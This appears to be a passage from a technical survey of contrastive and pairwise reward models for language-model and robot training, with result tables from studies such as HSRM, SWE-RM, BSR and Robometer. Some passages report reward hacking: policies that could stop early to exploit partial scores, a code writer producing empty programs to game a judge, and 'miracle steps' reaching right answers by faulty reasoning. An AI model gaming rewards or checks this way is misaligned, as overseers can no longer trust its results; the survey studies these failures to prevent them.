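A reward model that ranks solutions better should produce a better policy. Nath and colleagues used each reward model to train CodeLlama with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also trained CodeLlama with DPO, which needs no reward model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four runs.

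| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | PPO, ordinary reward | PPO, contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The contrastive reward gave the best result on every benchmark, beating the ordinary reward by an average of 1.7 points, weighted by benchmark size. DPO came close on GSM8k and MATH, but on all five unfamiliar benchmarks it left the policy slightly worse than before training. The biggest gain, 5 points on algebra222, is less impressive than it looks because it amounts to about 11 of the benchmark's 222 problems. The four runs varied only the PPO training, not the reward model's, so they don't show how much reward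 models trained the same way would differ.

Some of the gain may come from faster learning. In a separate run five times as long, the policy trained with the ordinary reward reached 80.5% on GSM8k, 45.2% on MATH and 70.7% on algebra222, about what the policy trained with the contrastive reward had achieved in the shorter runs. The contrastive reward still led by an average of 1.3 points across the benchmarks at the end of the long run, compared with 1.6 points a fifth of the way through.

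Nath and colleagues suggest that off-policy data limited the gains. Mixtral wrote the training solutions, but the policy is a CodeLlama model that writes differently and makes its own mistakes. As the policy changes during training, its solutions may also move further from those the reward model learned from. Nath and colleagues propose retraining the reward model on pairs from the current policy but didn't test this.

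They also point out that an unfinished answer can get a high score if it looks likely to end well. This helps when judging a half-written proof, but a short story that stops in the middle shouldn't score as well as a complete one, and a policy could exploit such scores by stopping early. The policy didn't seem to do this in the long PPO run, where response lengths and accuracy stayed fairly stable. But mathematics is a favourable test, because an answer that stops early has no final result to check, and the training pairs indirectly penalise that. The problem hasn't been tested on open-ended writing.

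### Contrastive losses without quality labels

Any extra task can act as regularisation by keeping the network from fitting accidental details of the training data. A gain from an added contrastive loss may therefore come from this effect rather than from the difference between good and bad responses. In *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind SSRR, added two contrastive losses that mostly don't depend on the quality of the responses.

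Both losses rely on dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's connections. Passing the same response through the network twice with different dropout gives two slightly different vectors. SimCSE, a method for training sentence representations, treats the two as a positive pair and all other responses in the batch as negatives, and applies an InfoNCE loss to the cosine similarities. SwAV, which comes from image recognition, assigns each vector to learned cluster centres instead of comparing responses directly. It then trains the network to predict the assignment of one version of a response from the other version.

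Neither loss uses the preference labels. In a batch of eight preference pairs, SimCSE pushes a chosen response away from the other seven chosen responses as strongly as from the eight rejected ones. All the information about quality therefore comes from the Bradley-Terry loss, which Chen and colleagues keep as the main loss.

They also tried a variant of each method that does use the labels, replacing the vector of each response with the vector of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. But as with CLARIFY's losses, swapping chosen and rejected in every pair would leave the SimCSE loss unchanged, so it can't determine which direction is better. It may even work against the Bradley-Terry loss, because SimCSE pushes the differences from separate pairs apart, while a linear reward head needs them to share a direction along which the chosen response scores higher.

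Chen and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 2 7B and tested them on two kinds of data similar to the training data and two unfamiliar kinds. The table gives the percentage of pairs the models ranked correctly.

| Test data | Ordinary | SwAV | SwAV, differences | SimCSE | SimCSE, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless | 73.69 | 74.09 | 73.59 | 74.58 | 73.77 |
| Summaries | 73.22 | 73.75 | 73.13 | 73.48 | 73.40 |
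| WebGPT (unfamiliar) | 60.21 | 62.77 | 62.10 | 60.35 | 62.10 |
| Stanford SHP (unfamiliar) | 52.05 | 53.11 | 53.51 | 53.69 | 54.34 |
| Average | 64.79 | 65.93 | 65.58 | 65.53 | 65.90 |

The average gains are between 0.74 and 1.14 points, mostly from the unfamiliar data. The versions that use the labels did no better overall than those that don't, as one would expect if the main benefit is regularisation.

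Other differences between the models could also account for gains of this size. Chen and colleagues applied the ranking loss to the dropout copies as well as to the original responses, so the contrastive models had extra regularisation beyond the contrastive loss. They also used batches of 16 instead of 32, which doubled the number of updates in the single pass through the data. They report no model with the same dropout and batch size but without the contrastive loss, so it's impossible to tell how much the contrast contributed.

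The results for SwAV also depend heavily on its settings. On the Helpful-Harmless data, changing only the number of cluster centres moved accuracy between 72.33% and 74.09%. Of the five numbers tried, only 20 centres beat the ordinary reward model. The paper states that the main SwAV model used 50 centres, but the reported gain of 0.40 points matches the sensitivity test's result for 20. With 50 centres, that test gives 73.59%, slightly below the ordinary model.

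The policies differed more than the reward models' accuracies would suggest. In comparisons judged mainly by GPT-4, the SimCSE policy beat the ordinary PPO policy on 66% of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and lost on 7%. On the general benchmark Arena-Hard, all four contrastive versions won 54% to 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. But their responses were 7% to 17% longer, and longer answers can look better to a judge.

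Regularisation is a less likely explanation for Nath and colleagues' gains in mathematics. If any contrastive task were enough, taking goals from arbitrary responses should also have helped, but it lowered the average AUROC. They ran no such test on the Helpful-Harmless data, so the 2.3-point gain there could still come mostly from regularisation. Their baseline there was also low. Chen and colleagues' ordinary reward model, built on an older and smaller language model, reached 73.7% on its own split of the same dataset, compared with 70.5% for Nath and colleagues' improved reward model.

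### Dense rewards since 2024

In *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shah, Wang and Yan used a contrastive model to reward reasoning steps. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make a target, such as making 8 from 3, 5, 2 and 6 with (6 − 2) × (5 − 3). They first used a language model to judge the text of each step, but this was slow and the smaller versions learned little. They replaced it with a network of under a million parameters that took only the numbers as input.

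The first version of this network learned a shortcut. It received the four starting numbers, the numbers left after some step, and a goal made up of numbers from later in the same solution. The network could often recognise the right goal from the starting numbers without judging the step. Its goal vectors ended up sorted into odd and even numbers. Shah and colleagues fixed this by removing the starting numbers from the input and using the target of the game as the goal.

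Even the corrected network made the policies worse. When rewarded only for correct final answers, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved about 80% of the games and a Llama model with 8 billion solved about 75%. Adding the contrastive reward lowered these to about 70% and 63%, although it helped the Llama model slightly in the first half of training. An exact program that checked whether the target was still reachable raised the Qwen model's success to about 90%. Rewards for single steps can therefore help in this game, but the learned ones were too noisy. The network trained on worked solutions from a search program, with the goals of other games as negatives rather than failed attempts. These negatives again resemble the arbitrary goals that failed in Nath and colleagues' tests.

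Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, reached for the same kind of signal without a contrastive loss on hidden states. His method trains the score at every token to predict the score at the end of the response. With $r_k$ for the score after token k and $r_K$ for the final score, it adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

$$0.01\sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2 + 0.1\sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_{k+1})^2.$$

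In both sums, the gradient changes only $r_k$ and treats the later score as a fixed target. The score that minimises the first penalty is the average final score of all responses that begin in the same way. If half of them end with a score of 2 and half with −1, the best score for the shared opening is 0.5. This average is a value function, the expected future reward from a given point. It depends on how the responses in the training data tend to continue, and Nikulkov found that the trained scores only approximate the true averages.

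When both responses in a pair were cut in half, an ordinary Llama 3.1 reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the better one 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Training with the two penalties raised this to 84.7% and hardly changed accuracy on complete responses (92.5% compared with 92.6%). The penalties need small weights, however. When Nikulkov used the first one alone with a weight of 1, accuracy on complete responses fell to 72.8%.

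On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in mathematical solutions, the method scored 44.9 out of 100 after training only on final outcomes. The best earlier outcome-trained model in the comparison scored 43.2, and a much larger model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3. PPO produced no better policies with this method than with an ordinary reward model, but peak memory use fell by up to 27% because one network could serve as both the reward model and the value model that PPO needs. Nikulkov didn't compare the method with Nath and colleagues', so it is unclear whether the contrast helps once each score predicts the final one.

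Other work from 2026 compares the policy's own hidden states across several fresh attempts at each problem. This avoids the off-policy data that limited Nath and colleagues. *CoLVR* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, takes one correct attempt as the positive and the incorrect attempts as negatives. It adds an InfoNCE comparison of their hidden states to the rewards for format and the correct answer. *Right Makes Might* (2026) uses no negatives and rewards correct attempts for having similar hidden states at a particular position. Both methods push correct attempts to resemble each other, which could penalise an unusual but valid solution, much as SARA's reward penalises an unfamiliar gait. *CoLVR* uses a contrastive reward instead of strict alignment partly to leave room for exploration.

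*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) uses the contrast more cautiously, only to weight tokens during training. It measures the distance between the hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, one stretch of text at a time. The distance grows where the attempts diverge, and tokens in those stretches get more weight. The check of the final answer still determines whether an attempt counts as good or bad, so a misleading distance can emphasize the wrong tokens but can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

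## Ranking correct attempts above incorrect ones in mathematics, code and agent tasks

Hidden states can also be the input to a separate reward model, which leaves the language model unchanged. Li and Zhu (2026) trained such a model, the Hidden-State Reward Model (HSRM), to pick the best of several solutions to a mathematical problem. HSRM needs no human preferences, because checking the final answers sorts the solutions into correct and incorrect ones. Nath and colleagues used similar pairs of correct and incorrect solutions but added a contrastive loss on the hidden states, whereas HSRM's contrastive loss applies only to the scores.

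### Scoring a solution without rereading it

Most reward models for mathematics are separate networks that process the full text of a finished solution. HSRM instead reuses vectors that the generator, the language model that wrote the solution, computed while writing. A program splits the solution into steps, mostly at line breaks, and keeps the last-layer hidden state just before each split, which gives one vector per step. A two-layer transformer processes this sequence of vectors, and a linear layer turns the average of its outputs into one score. The network has between 2 and 3.4 million parameters, depending on the generator.

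For each training problem, the generator writes 64 solutions. If m of them are correct, with scores $s^+_1$ to $s^+_m$, and k are incorrect, with scores $s^-_1$ to $s^-_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{HSRM} = -\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{k} \log \sigma(s^+_a - s^-_b).$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair. A problem with 48 correct and 16 incorrect solutions has 768 pairs. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives every problem the same weight, whether it has 63 pairs or 1,024.

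No pair contains two correct solutions, because the labels don't rank one above the other. Their scores can still differ, but the loss tends to draw them together. Suppose two correct solutions score 2 and 0, and an incorrect one scores −1. Their gaps over the incorrect one are 3 and 1, so the loss pushes the first solution's score up with a factor of 0.05 and the second's with a factor of 0.27.

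ListMLE, an older ranking loss, doesn't allow ties. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, first the best item in the list, then the best of the rest, and so on, and maximises the probability of the series. If there are 48 correct solutions, the training program has to put them in an arbitrary order, which the model is then trained to reproduce.

### Results, and what the loss contributed

Li and Zhu tested HSRM with four Qwen3 generators of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on four mathematics benchmarks. Each generator wrote eight solutions per problem, and the reward model picked one. HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text-based reward model with about 55 million parameters, in 15 of the 16 pairings of generator and benchmark. EORM also learns from outcome labels with a Bradley-Terry loss, so this result favours hidden states over text but provides little evidence about the contrastive loss.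 A 7-billion-parameter model trained to score individual steps did about as well as HSRM on GSM8K and better on the harder benchmarks, especially the AIME competition problems.

Li and Zhu found that simple rules, such as picking the shortest solution or the one to which the generator assigned the highest probability, also came close to HSRM. Against the best rule for each combination, HSRM won 12 times, tied twice and lost twice, but its largest lead was 2.4 points. This comparison favors the rules, because the best one was chosen after seeing the results and nobody would know in advance which to use.

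For the smallest Qwen3 generator, Li and Zhu also trained the same network separately with the pairwise loss, ListMLE and binary classification. Within-problem AUROC compares only solutions to the same problem. The table gives averages and standard deviations over training runs.

| Benchmark | Loss | Accuracy of the pick | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pairwise | 85.9% ± 0.6 | 0.718 ± 0.007 |
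| GSM8K | ListMLE | 84.6% ± 1.4 | 0.694 ± 0.027 |
| GSM8K | Classification | 83.9% ± 0.5 | 0.687 ± 0.006 |
| MATH-500 | Pairwise | 66.9% ± 0.9 | 0.620 ± 0.014 |
| MATH-500 | ListMLE | 66.7% ± 1.4 | 0.614 ± 0.016 |
| MATH-500 | Classification | 66.6% ± 2.2 | 0.587 ± 0.017 |

The pairwise loss had a real advantage on GSM8K, where it beat classification by two points. Any advantage on MATH-500 is uncertain, because accuracy differed by about one problem in 300, well within the spread between runs. The AUROC results are clearer, but the pairwise loss is almost a smooth version of AUROC, so it should do well on that measure. It is unclear whether ranking the solutions or leaving correct ones tied helped more, because ListMLE, which ranks without ties, was closer to classification on GSM8K but closer to the pairwise loss in AUROC on MATH-500.

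HSRM also works less well with generators that reason at length before answering. When it was given the hidden states from Qwen3-4B's whole reasoning trace, its within-problem AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.672. Using only the hidden states from the final written answer raised this to 0.884. Li and Zhu suggest that states in the middle of a trace may reflect a mistaken idea that the generator later corrects.

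### Problems without mixed outcomes

If all 64 solutions to a problem are correct, or all are incorrect, there are no pairs and HSRM drops the problem from training. With n independent attempts and a solve rate of p, the chance of getting at least one of each is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

| Solve rate | Mixed outcomes in 8 attempts | Mixed outcomes in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
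| 80% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

The formula is symmetric, so a solve rate of 5% gives the same result as 95%. These figures apply when every problem is equally hard. If a generator always solves 95 problems out of 100 and never solves the other five, its average solve rate is 95%, but no problem yields a pair.

As a generator improves, the same problems therefore provide less contrast between correct and incorrect attempts. Using harder problems or sampling more attempts per problem helps, though more attempts take more computation. A classification loss can still use the dropped problems, since it needs no pairs. But 64 correct solutions to an easy problem mainly train a classifier to recognize that the problem is easy, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same problem.

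### Pairwise training and pairwise judging in code

In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) compared the same two kinds of loss on Python programs. They sampled programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ran tests to label them, and trained one reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and another with a classification loss. When they used each reward model to choose among several new programs, the Bradley-Terry model did better on both benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. The paper shows these results only as curves, and the training set had just 374 problems. The printed formula for the classification loss also has an error in the term for incorrect programs, which is probably a misprint, but the same error in the code would have put classification at a disadvantage.

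Jain and colleagues also measured how much a learned reward adds when tests are available. Their trained generator could revise each program up to twice after receiving test results. On MBPP, accuracy was 37.9% when one of five programs was selected at random at each turn, 45.1% with selection by the reward model and 49.8% with selection by the problem's public tests. Using the reward model to break ties on the public tests raised accuracy to 50.7%. The reward model was up to 4.3 points better when trained on the current generator's programs instead of the original model's.

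Comparing solutions in pairs can also help without a pairwise training loss. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to score their own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. In the pairwise version, a solution's final score is its share of wins, with more weight for wins by a wide margin. To reduce the number of model calls, a tournament mostly matches solutions with similar scores.

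With 16 solutions per problem, pairwise judging raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the CodeContests benchmark from 66.1% to 73.3%. On SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches per issue. The patches chosen by pairwise judging resolved 33.3% of the issues, compared with 28.3% for single judging and 26.3% for always taking the first patch. Pairwise judging often used more calls, but it was still more accurate than single judging when Singh and colleagues fixed the total number of calls. With 64 calls for writing and judging, Qwen3-4B averaged 45% on code with pairwise judging and about 33% with single judging.

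Scoring attempts individually failed partly because the scores clustered near the maximum. On one problem, the judge gave 12 of 16 programs the full 10 points, although only four were correct, and it picked one that was too slow for large inputs. Comparing the programs directly revealed the difference in speed.

Singh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one model both to write code and to judge it. The judge sees two programs together, but each score is rewarded separately, and only if it is within 0.2 of the correct value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. On LiveCodeBench-v5, this model reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for one trained to judge single programs. Both models had absolute targets, so the gain probably comes from seeing a second program rather than from a ranking loss.

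The training also had to prevent two shortcuts. Without the 0.2 limit, the judge gave everything a middling score. When pairs could contain two incorrect programs, the writer could end up producing empty programs, which earned the judge's reward because they are easy to judge correctly. Singh and colleagues therefore required at least one correct program in every pair.

### What ranking gives up

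Because of the 0.2 limit, when a program has a 70% chance of being correct, the judge earns the most on average by giving it a score of 1 and earns nothing by giving it 0.7. Its scores therefore can't serve as calibrated probabilities, which would mean, for example, that about 70% of the programs that score 0.7 are correct. A developer can use the scores to choose the best of eight attempts, but not to tell whether that attempt is good enough to use.

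HSRM's pairwise loss gives uncalibrated scores for a different reason, because adding a constant to all the scores for one problem doesn't change the loss. With unlimited data, solutions with 80% and 50% chances of being correct would have scores 1.39 apart, the difference in their log-odds, but the same constant could be added to both. In principle, the scores therefore lack only information about how hard the problem is, but in practice training can also keep widening the gaps between them, which makes the sizes of the gaps unreliable too.

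The missing constant in the rewards may not matter for reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several attempts at each task and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, which cancels any constant the attempts share. Unreliable gaps between the rewards remain, and they can make the policy learn too much from one attempt and too little from another.

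*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that this matters. Its reward model reads a software agent's whole trajectory and predicts YES or NO for whether the final code passes the tests. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Two early versions were almost equally good at choosing among finished attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But reinforcement learning improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other.

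The version that caused the collapse had three times the other version's calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rates of trajectories with similar scores. Its AUROC over all trajectories was also 0.095 lower, so Shum and colleagues can't separate the effect of calibration from that of telling successes and failures apart. Both versions were classifiers, so the experiment doesn't compare classification with ranking. It does show that how accurately a reward model picks the best attempt is a poor guide to how it will work in training.

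Calibration and selection can also diverge in the other direction. Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of successful to failed trajectories in the training data while keeping the total fixed. The table shows the results for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successes to failures | AUROC | Calibration error | Issues resolved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
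| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The calibration error more than quadrupled, but the share of resolved issues hardly changed. A classifier trained mostly on failures predicts lower odds of success. In theory, changing the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8 divides those odds by 16, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.06. The ranking of the trajectories stays the same, and shifting the log-odds by a constant would undo the change, which makes this kind of miscalibration easier to correct than a wrong ranking.

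The final reward model was trained on many more examples than the small early versions and had a much lower calibration error. An agent trained with it by reinforcement learning resolved 3 percentage points more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified than one trained on test results alone. A reward model can therefore improve training even when tests are available, partly because it can distinguish between two attempts that both fail.

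### When the outcome label is wrong

Some labels are wrong because the check is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counted such errors in 500 answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equal fraction 448/15625. A language model checker did worse, rejecting 81 correct answers and accepting 168 wrong ones, including a solution whose answer box was empty.

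Li and Zhu combined the two kinds of check. They sent solutions that didn't pass the rule-based check to a language model, which was also given the reference answer. This changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels (3.1%), nearly all from incorrect to correct. Having the reference answer should make the model's check more reliable, but they report no human review of its decisions.

Rejecting correct answers is particularly harmful with a ranking loss. If all 64 solutions to an easy problem are correct, the problem should contribute no training pairs. But if the checker wrongly rejects one solution, 63 pairs train the reward model to score it below the others. If a checker rejected 3% of correct solutions at random, 86% of such problems would contain at least one false negative. Real errors affect fewer problems because they cluster in those whose answers can take several forms. In those problems,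 the format of the answer becomes a nuisance feature, which helps predict the checker's label but has no bearing on correctness.

A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such cases from a 4-billion-parameter model into six kinds. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another kind, the "miracle step", the right result appears after steps that don't lead to it. Mang and colleagues suspect memorisation, because the model could often produce these answers without reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely direct guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds.

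Estimates of how often models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning depend heavily on the problems and on what counts as an error. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had only ever answered correctly in this way. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 counted solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were faulty in the same way. Ordinary questions should give lower rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a reasoning error in 24 correct answers among 237 traces, but the model lacked a valid argument for its answer in only two of them. Most of the errors were slips that didn't affect the conclusion. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that general-purpose models had a much higher rate than specialised mathematical models on AIME problems.

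Memorised answers may be a particular problem for HSRM. If the generator's hidden states already contain the answer, the reward model can recognise a correct solution without evaluating its steps. Li and Zhu measured only whether the final answer was correct, so their results wouldn't show whether this happened.

The opposite error occurs when a mostly sound attempt fails. In *Beyond Success and Failure*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe computer-use agents that follow the right procedure for most of a task and then make one mistake at the end, though they don't count how often this happens. An outcome-based loss ranks such an attempt below one that reached the right result by luck, which gives the wrong training signal for nearly every step.

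In software, labels are only as accurate as the tests that produce them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found patches that passed all of the developers' tests but were still wrong. Of the patches that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made extra, faulty changes to the program's behaviour. A reward model trained on these labels may learn to tolerate unnecessary changes. Tests can also be too strict. Shum and colleagues point out that tests from real projects are often overly specific, and some are unrelated to the issue.

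Judging the steps can correct some of these errors. Mang and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each problem and trained a reward model to grade whole solutions against it. Reinforcement learning with these grades cut miracle steps by 71%. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one fully valid solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, while the share where the policy reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning fell from 31.2% to 21.3%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) keeps the outcome check and uses judgements of the process to filter training solutions. Both methods need a judge that can recognise a bad step, so the judge's mistakes can introduce new errors.

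### Grading attempts with the same outcome

Even with perfect labels, two failed attempts get the same test result, though one agent may have found the faulty file and made a plausible repair while the other edited files at random. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grade such attempts in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* with a method called Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR). The policy compares its own attempts at a task, without a separate reward model, and only compares those with the same test result.

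For each task the policy makes eight attempts. It then reads summaries of two failed attempts, picks the one that made better progress and marks the preference as slight, clear or strong. It also sees the correct patch, which it doesn't have while solving the task. A Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores, with more weight for stronger preferences. After some rescaling, each attempt has a grade $q$ between −1 and 1, and those close to the average get zero. The final reward is

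$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q & \text{if the attempt passed,}\\ a_0 q & \text{if it failed,}\end{cases} \qquad a_0+a_1<1.$$

A passing attempt scores at least $1-a_1$ and a failing one at most $a_0$, so the judge cannot rank a failure above a success. In the main experiments, $a_0$ was 0.15 and $a_1$ was zero, so the judge graded only failures.

This limit preserves the order of the rewards, but a failed attempt can still be reinforced. Wu and colleagues used an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose one attempt passed, the best failure got 0.15, the worst got −0.15 and the other five got zero. The best failure's advantage is then 0.15 − 0.85/7, or about +0.03, compared with −0.14 without the grades, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to repeat it. If all eight attempts failed, the same grades would give the best one an advantage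 of 0.17 instead of zero.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the group with eight failures, this would raise the best failure's advantage to 2.0, not far below the 2.6 that a single success gets among seven ungraded failures. The small value of $a_0$ would then offer little protection against reinforcing failed attempts.

BSR improved the average success rate in every setting that Wu and colleagues tested. The table compares it with training on test results alone.

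| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With BSR | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | With BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The gains are small, and the reported spread covers only repeated evaluations of the same trained policy, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Judging added about 20% to the training time, but extra training alone doesn't explain the result, since BSR after 270 steps beat the 14-billion-parameter baseline after 400.

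A control with random grades of the same size scored 30.9%, no better than tests alone, so the order of the failures seems to matter. Grading only the successes gave 32.0%, and grading both groups gave 33.1%. Both versions slightly lowered the share of issues that the policy solved at least once in three tries, from 45.0% to 44.0% and 44.6% respectively. Grading only the failures raised it to 46.6%. Preferring tidy successes may have made the policy's attempts less varied.

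Wu and colleagues checked the judge by having a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 comparisons at regular intervals. The two models agreed only moderately, with an F1 score mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for random choices. Agreement fell somewhat late in training. Access to the correct patch may also lead the judge to rank attempts that resemble it above different but equally promising repairs.

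Gu and colleagues had the same motive for LACL-GUI, which changes the policy's training objective directly and has no reward model. Among successful attempts at a computer task, it favours shorter ones. Among failures, it penalises an attempt less the longer its screens matched those of a successful run. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way completed 50.0% of 222 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, compared with 47.3% when trained with a similar objective without these preferences. The difference is six tasks, and Gu and colleagues used the same tasks for training and for choosing the best checkpoint. Unlike BSR, LACL-GUI discards every group in which all attempts had the same outcome, so it can't learn from tasks that the policy always fails.

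## Robot reward models trained on progress and trajectory comparisons

A robot's failed attempts are often harder to grade than a software agent's, because there is usually no test to run and no correct patch to compare with. A general robot reward model receives only a video and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table". Developers have mostly trained such models on successful demonstrations, where a simple rule gives every frame a label. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also trained their model to compare whole trajectories, so it could learn from failures that nobody had scored. Their ablations measure how much the comparisons and the failures improved the reward.

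### Progress labels for successes and failures

Progress runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 when it is complete. In an expert recording of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so frame 30 of 120 gets 0.25. Nobody has to annotate the frames. The labels also put the rewards for all tasks on one absolute scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss can't do.

Even for experts, the rule is only approximate. It assumes a steady pace, so a pause of ten frames counts as ten frames of progress. Recordings also tend to continue after the task is done, for example while the operator returns the arm to its resting position. Liang and colleagues therefore watched ten recordings from each source, marked where the task was complete, and set a cutoff for that source between 70% and 100% of a recording's length. Where the endings varied too much for a single cutoff, they used the recordings only for comparisons.

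No such rule works for failures. Suppose a robot picks up a marker, carries it most of the way to a pen holder and drops it on the floor. Labelling by time would give the last frame a 1, even though the marker is on the floor. A person labelling the frames would have to decide how much the grasp was worth, and whether the marker is further from the goal on the floor than it was on the table at the start. They could much more easily say that a recording in which the marker ends up in the holder is better.

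### Making failures out of successes

Developers can also manufacture failures whose labels they know. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, did this by playing part of a success backwards. Their program cuts a recording at a random frame i and appends some of the preceding frames in reverse order. If the robot had just grasped a cup, it now seems to let go and back away. The label of the t-th reversed frame is

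$$\frac{i-t}{T}.$$

For example, in a ten-frame recording cut at frame 6, the labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The program also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and labels every frame in those pairs 0. As in TW-CRL, the reward model fits these labels by squared error and does not compare trajectories.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the rewards correctly ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts on 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it (1 is a perfect match). They also tested Video-Language Critic, an earlier method that learns to score later frames of a video above earlier ones. When trained only on successful demonstrations, it gave rewards that rose with time in new successful videos (a correlation of 0.64), but its rank correlation on the mixed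 attempts was −0.18. Comparing moments within successes evidently wasn't enough for it to learn to recognize failure.

Rewinding can only produce failures that look like a success in reverse. For example, a rewound video of a robot picking up a cup shows the gripper lowering it gently back onto the table, not dropping it. Some rewound videos are physically impossible, such as a pouring video in which the contents fly back into the cup. Zhang and colleagues argue that impossible sequences do no harm because a policy never produces them, but for the same reason they probably teach the reward model little about real spills.

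In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) paired robot videos with new instructions. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, their program might generate an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which the robot has only partly carried out, or to clean the pot, which it hasn't started. The program also cuts successful videos short. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then checks each example against a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The resulting reward model gives each whole trajectory a single score on this scale.

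Training on these manufactured failures reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's average error on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85 points. But most of the benchmark's subsets contain human-checked failures made in the same two ways. The RoboArena subset contains real attempts by robot policies, scored by human evaluators. On that subset, the error was 0.81 with the manufactured failures and 0.80 without them.

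The training data already included real failures from RoboArena, so manufactured failures may have added little there. The other training recordings were all successes with the top score of 5. Without manufactured failures, a reward model could learn to give a 5 to any video that resembled those recordings, which may explain much of the error of 1.45.

### Three losses on one network

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. In training, it takes an instruction and two videos. Three small networks, called heads, compute outputs from its hidden states. For each frame of the first video, the progress head predicts a probability distribution over ten intervals between 0 and 1, and the mean of this distribution is the reward. The success head gives the probability that the task is complete at that frame. The preference head computes a number u after both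 videos, and σ(u) is the probability that the first video is better.

The total loss adds the three parts with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{prog} + \mathcal{L}_{succ} + \mathcal{L}_{pref}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{pref} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(u) & \text{if the first is better,}\\ -\log(1-\sigma(u)) & \text{if the second is better.}\end{cases}$$

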